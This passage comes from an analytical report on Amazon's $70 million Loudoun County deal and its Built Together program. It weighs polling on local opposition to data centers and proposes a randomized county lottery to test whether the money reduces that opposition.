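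### What the Loudoun deal shows about money and consent

Loudoun's $70 million deal gave it the land and the housing money along with a promise that Amazon wouldn't build data centers, so it is a poor example of a company buying consent.

Amazon may have made the gifts to help win the county approval it needs to turn the roughly 97 acres it still owns into housing. Developers in Virginia often offer land or cash when they ask for a rezoning, and the county promised Amazon a fast decision. The donation therefore looks at least partly like an ordinary real estate deal. The deal also limits Amazon's loss, since land for housing in Ashburn is valuable.

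The county gave up money too. Its existing data centers pay an average of about $21 per square foot in property tax each year. At that rate, the 800,000 square feet Amazon planned would have brought in about $17 million a year, so the $70 million in gifts equals roughly four years of the lost tax. New housing will bring in some tax, but also children who need schools.

Officials were apparently willing to lose that revenue, which suggests that money has limited influence in a place like Loudoun. The county is rich and already gets much of its budget from data centers, so it can afford to refuse a few more. A poor county considering its first data center might decide differently. The published terms pay Loudoun for a plan without data centers, so they don't show whether a bigger offer could have won approval for the original plan.

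It is also unclear whether Built Together played any part. The opposition began months before the program, and Randall said only that the meetings with Amazon took place "over the past weeks". The same public anger could have led Amazon both to launch the fund and to drop the project. Weissman told Hong that Loudoun "will be a focus" for Built Together, including college aid and money for local projects. That is some evidence against the bribery charge, because the county will get help despite blocking one Amazon project, though it still hosts many others.

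### Opposition since the launch

National polls after 2 October show no drop in opposition. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that in late October, half of Americans opposed having a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January and the highest level since Politico began asking. People were also more likely to vote against candidates who support building data centers than for them, the reverse of ten months earlier.

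After the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* said that opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the elections. The 57% figure, from 23 November, is lower than the 61% in an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, but the pollsters asked different groups different questions, so the gap doesn't mean that opposition fell.

These polls don't show that Built Together failed, either. Opposition was already rising quickly. Annenberg's 61% was 12 points higher than in February and March, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers by then. Opposition might have risen faster without Amazon's money. Most people have probably never heard of the program, and hardly any of the money had reached communities by the time of the Politico poll.

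A national poll could also miss a local effect. Suppose a tenth of Americans live in counties that get money from Amazon, and the money reduces opposition there by 10 percentage points. National opposition would fall by only one point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

On 3 December, Moore (2026) reported in *'We are part of a community'* that Amazon was looking to "give back and make better investments" as opposition to data centers grew. The company's Louisiana training center followed a day later.

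A lottery, like the one suggested for the retrofits, could show whether the money reduces opposition. Amazon can't start everywhere at once, so it could choose at random which counties get money first and pay an independent pollster to survey residents there and in the counties still waiting. The survey should ask separately about existing data centers and new ones, since a resident grateful for a fire station may still not want a second campus.
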